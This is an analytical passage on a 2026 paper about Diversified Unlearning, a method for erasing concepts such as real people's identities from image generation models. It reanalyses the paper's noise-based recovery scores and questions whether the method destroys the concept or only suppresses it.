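In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present Diversified Unlearning, an add-on for existing erasure methods. Most methods identify the concept by a keyword. The add-on replaces the keyword with a set of prompts that show the concept in different contexts, so that erasure covers more of the ways the concept can appear. The paper's hypothesis is that keyword methods lean towards avoidance, while the diversified versions behave more like destruction.

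One noise-based test used models that had erased ten real people. A vision-language model scored how closely the pictures resembled the erased people, on a scale converted to percentages. Under added noise, AP (adversarial preservation), an existing erasure method, scored 39.6, and its diversified version scored 14.9. These figures are average resemblance scores, not the share of pictures that show the person, although the paper calls them recovery rates.

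Under ordinary prompts, AP scored 13.6 and the diversified version scored 6.1. If the two tests used comparable prompts, noise raised AP's score by a factor of 2.9 and the diversified version's by a factor of 2.4. Most of the diversified version's advantage was already there without noise. The concept is harder to bring back in the diversified model in absolute terms, but noise still more than doubles that model's score, as one would expect if some avoidance remained.

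The side effects also differ from those that Lu and colleagues associate with destruction. In their tests, the methods that resisted best did the most harm to unrelated concepts. The diversified version of AP preserved other people far better than AP itself did, with a resemblance score of 51.2 compared with 15.0. This makes the label "destruction" less certain. Covering the concept's many descriptions better could produce the same results by blocking more routes to it, without lowering its probability under the null text.
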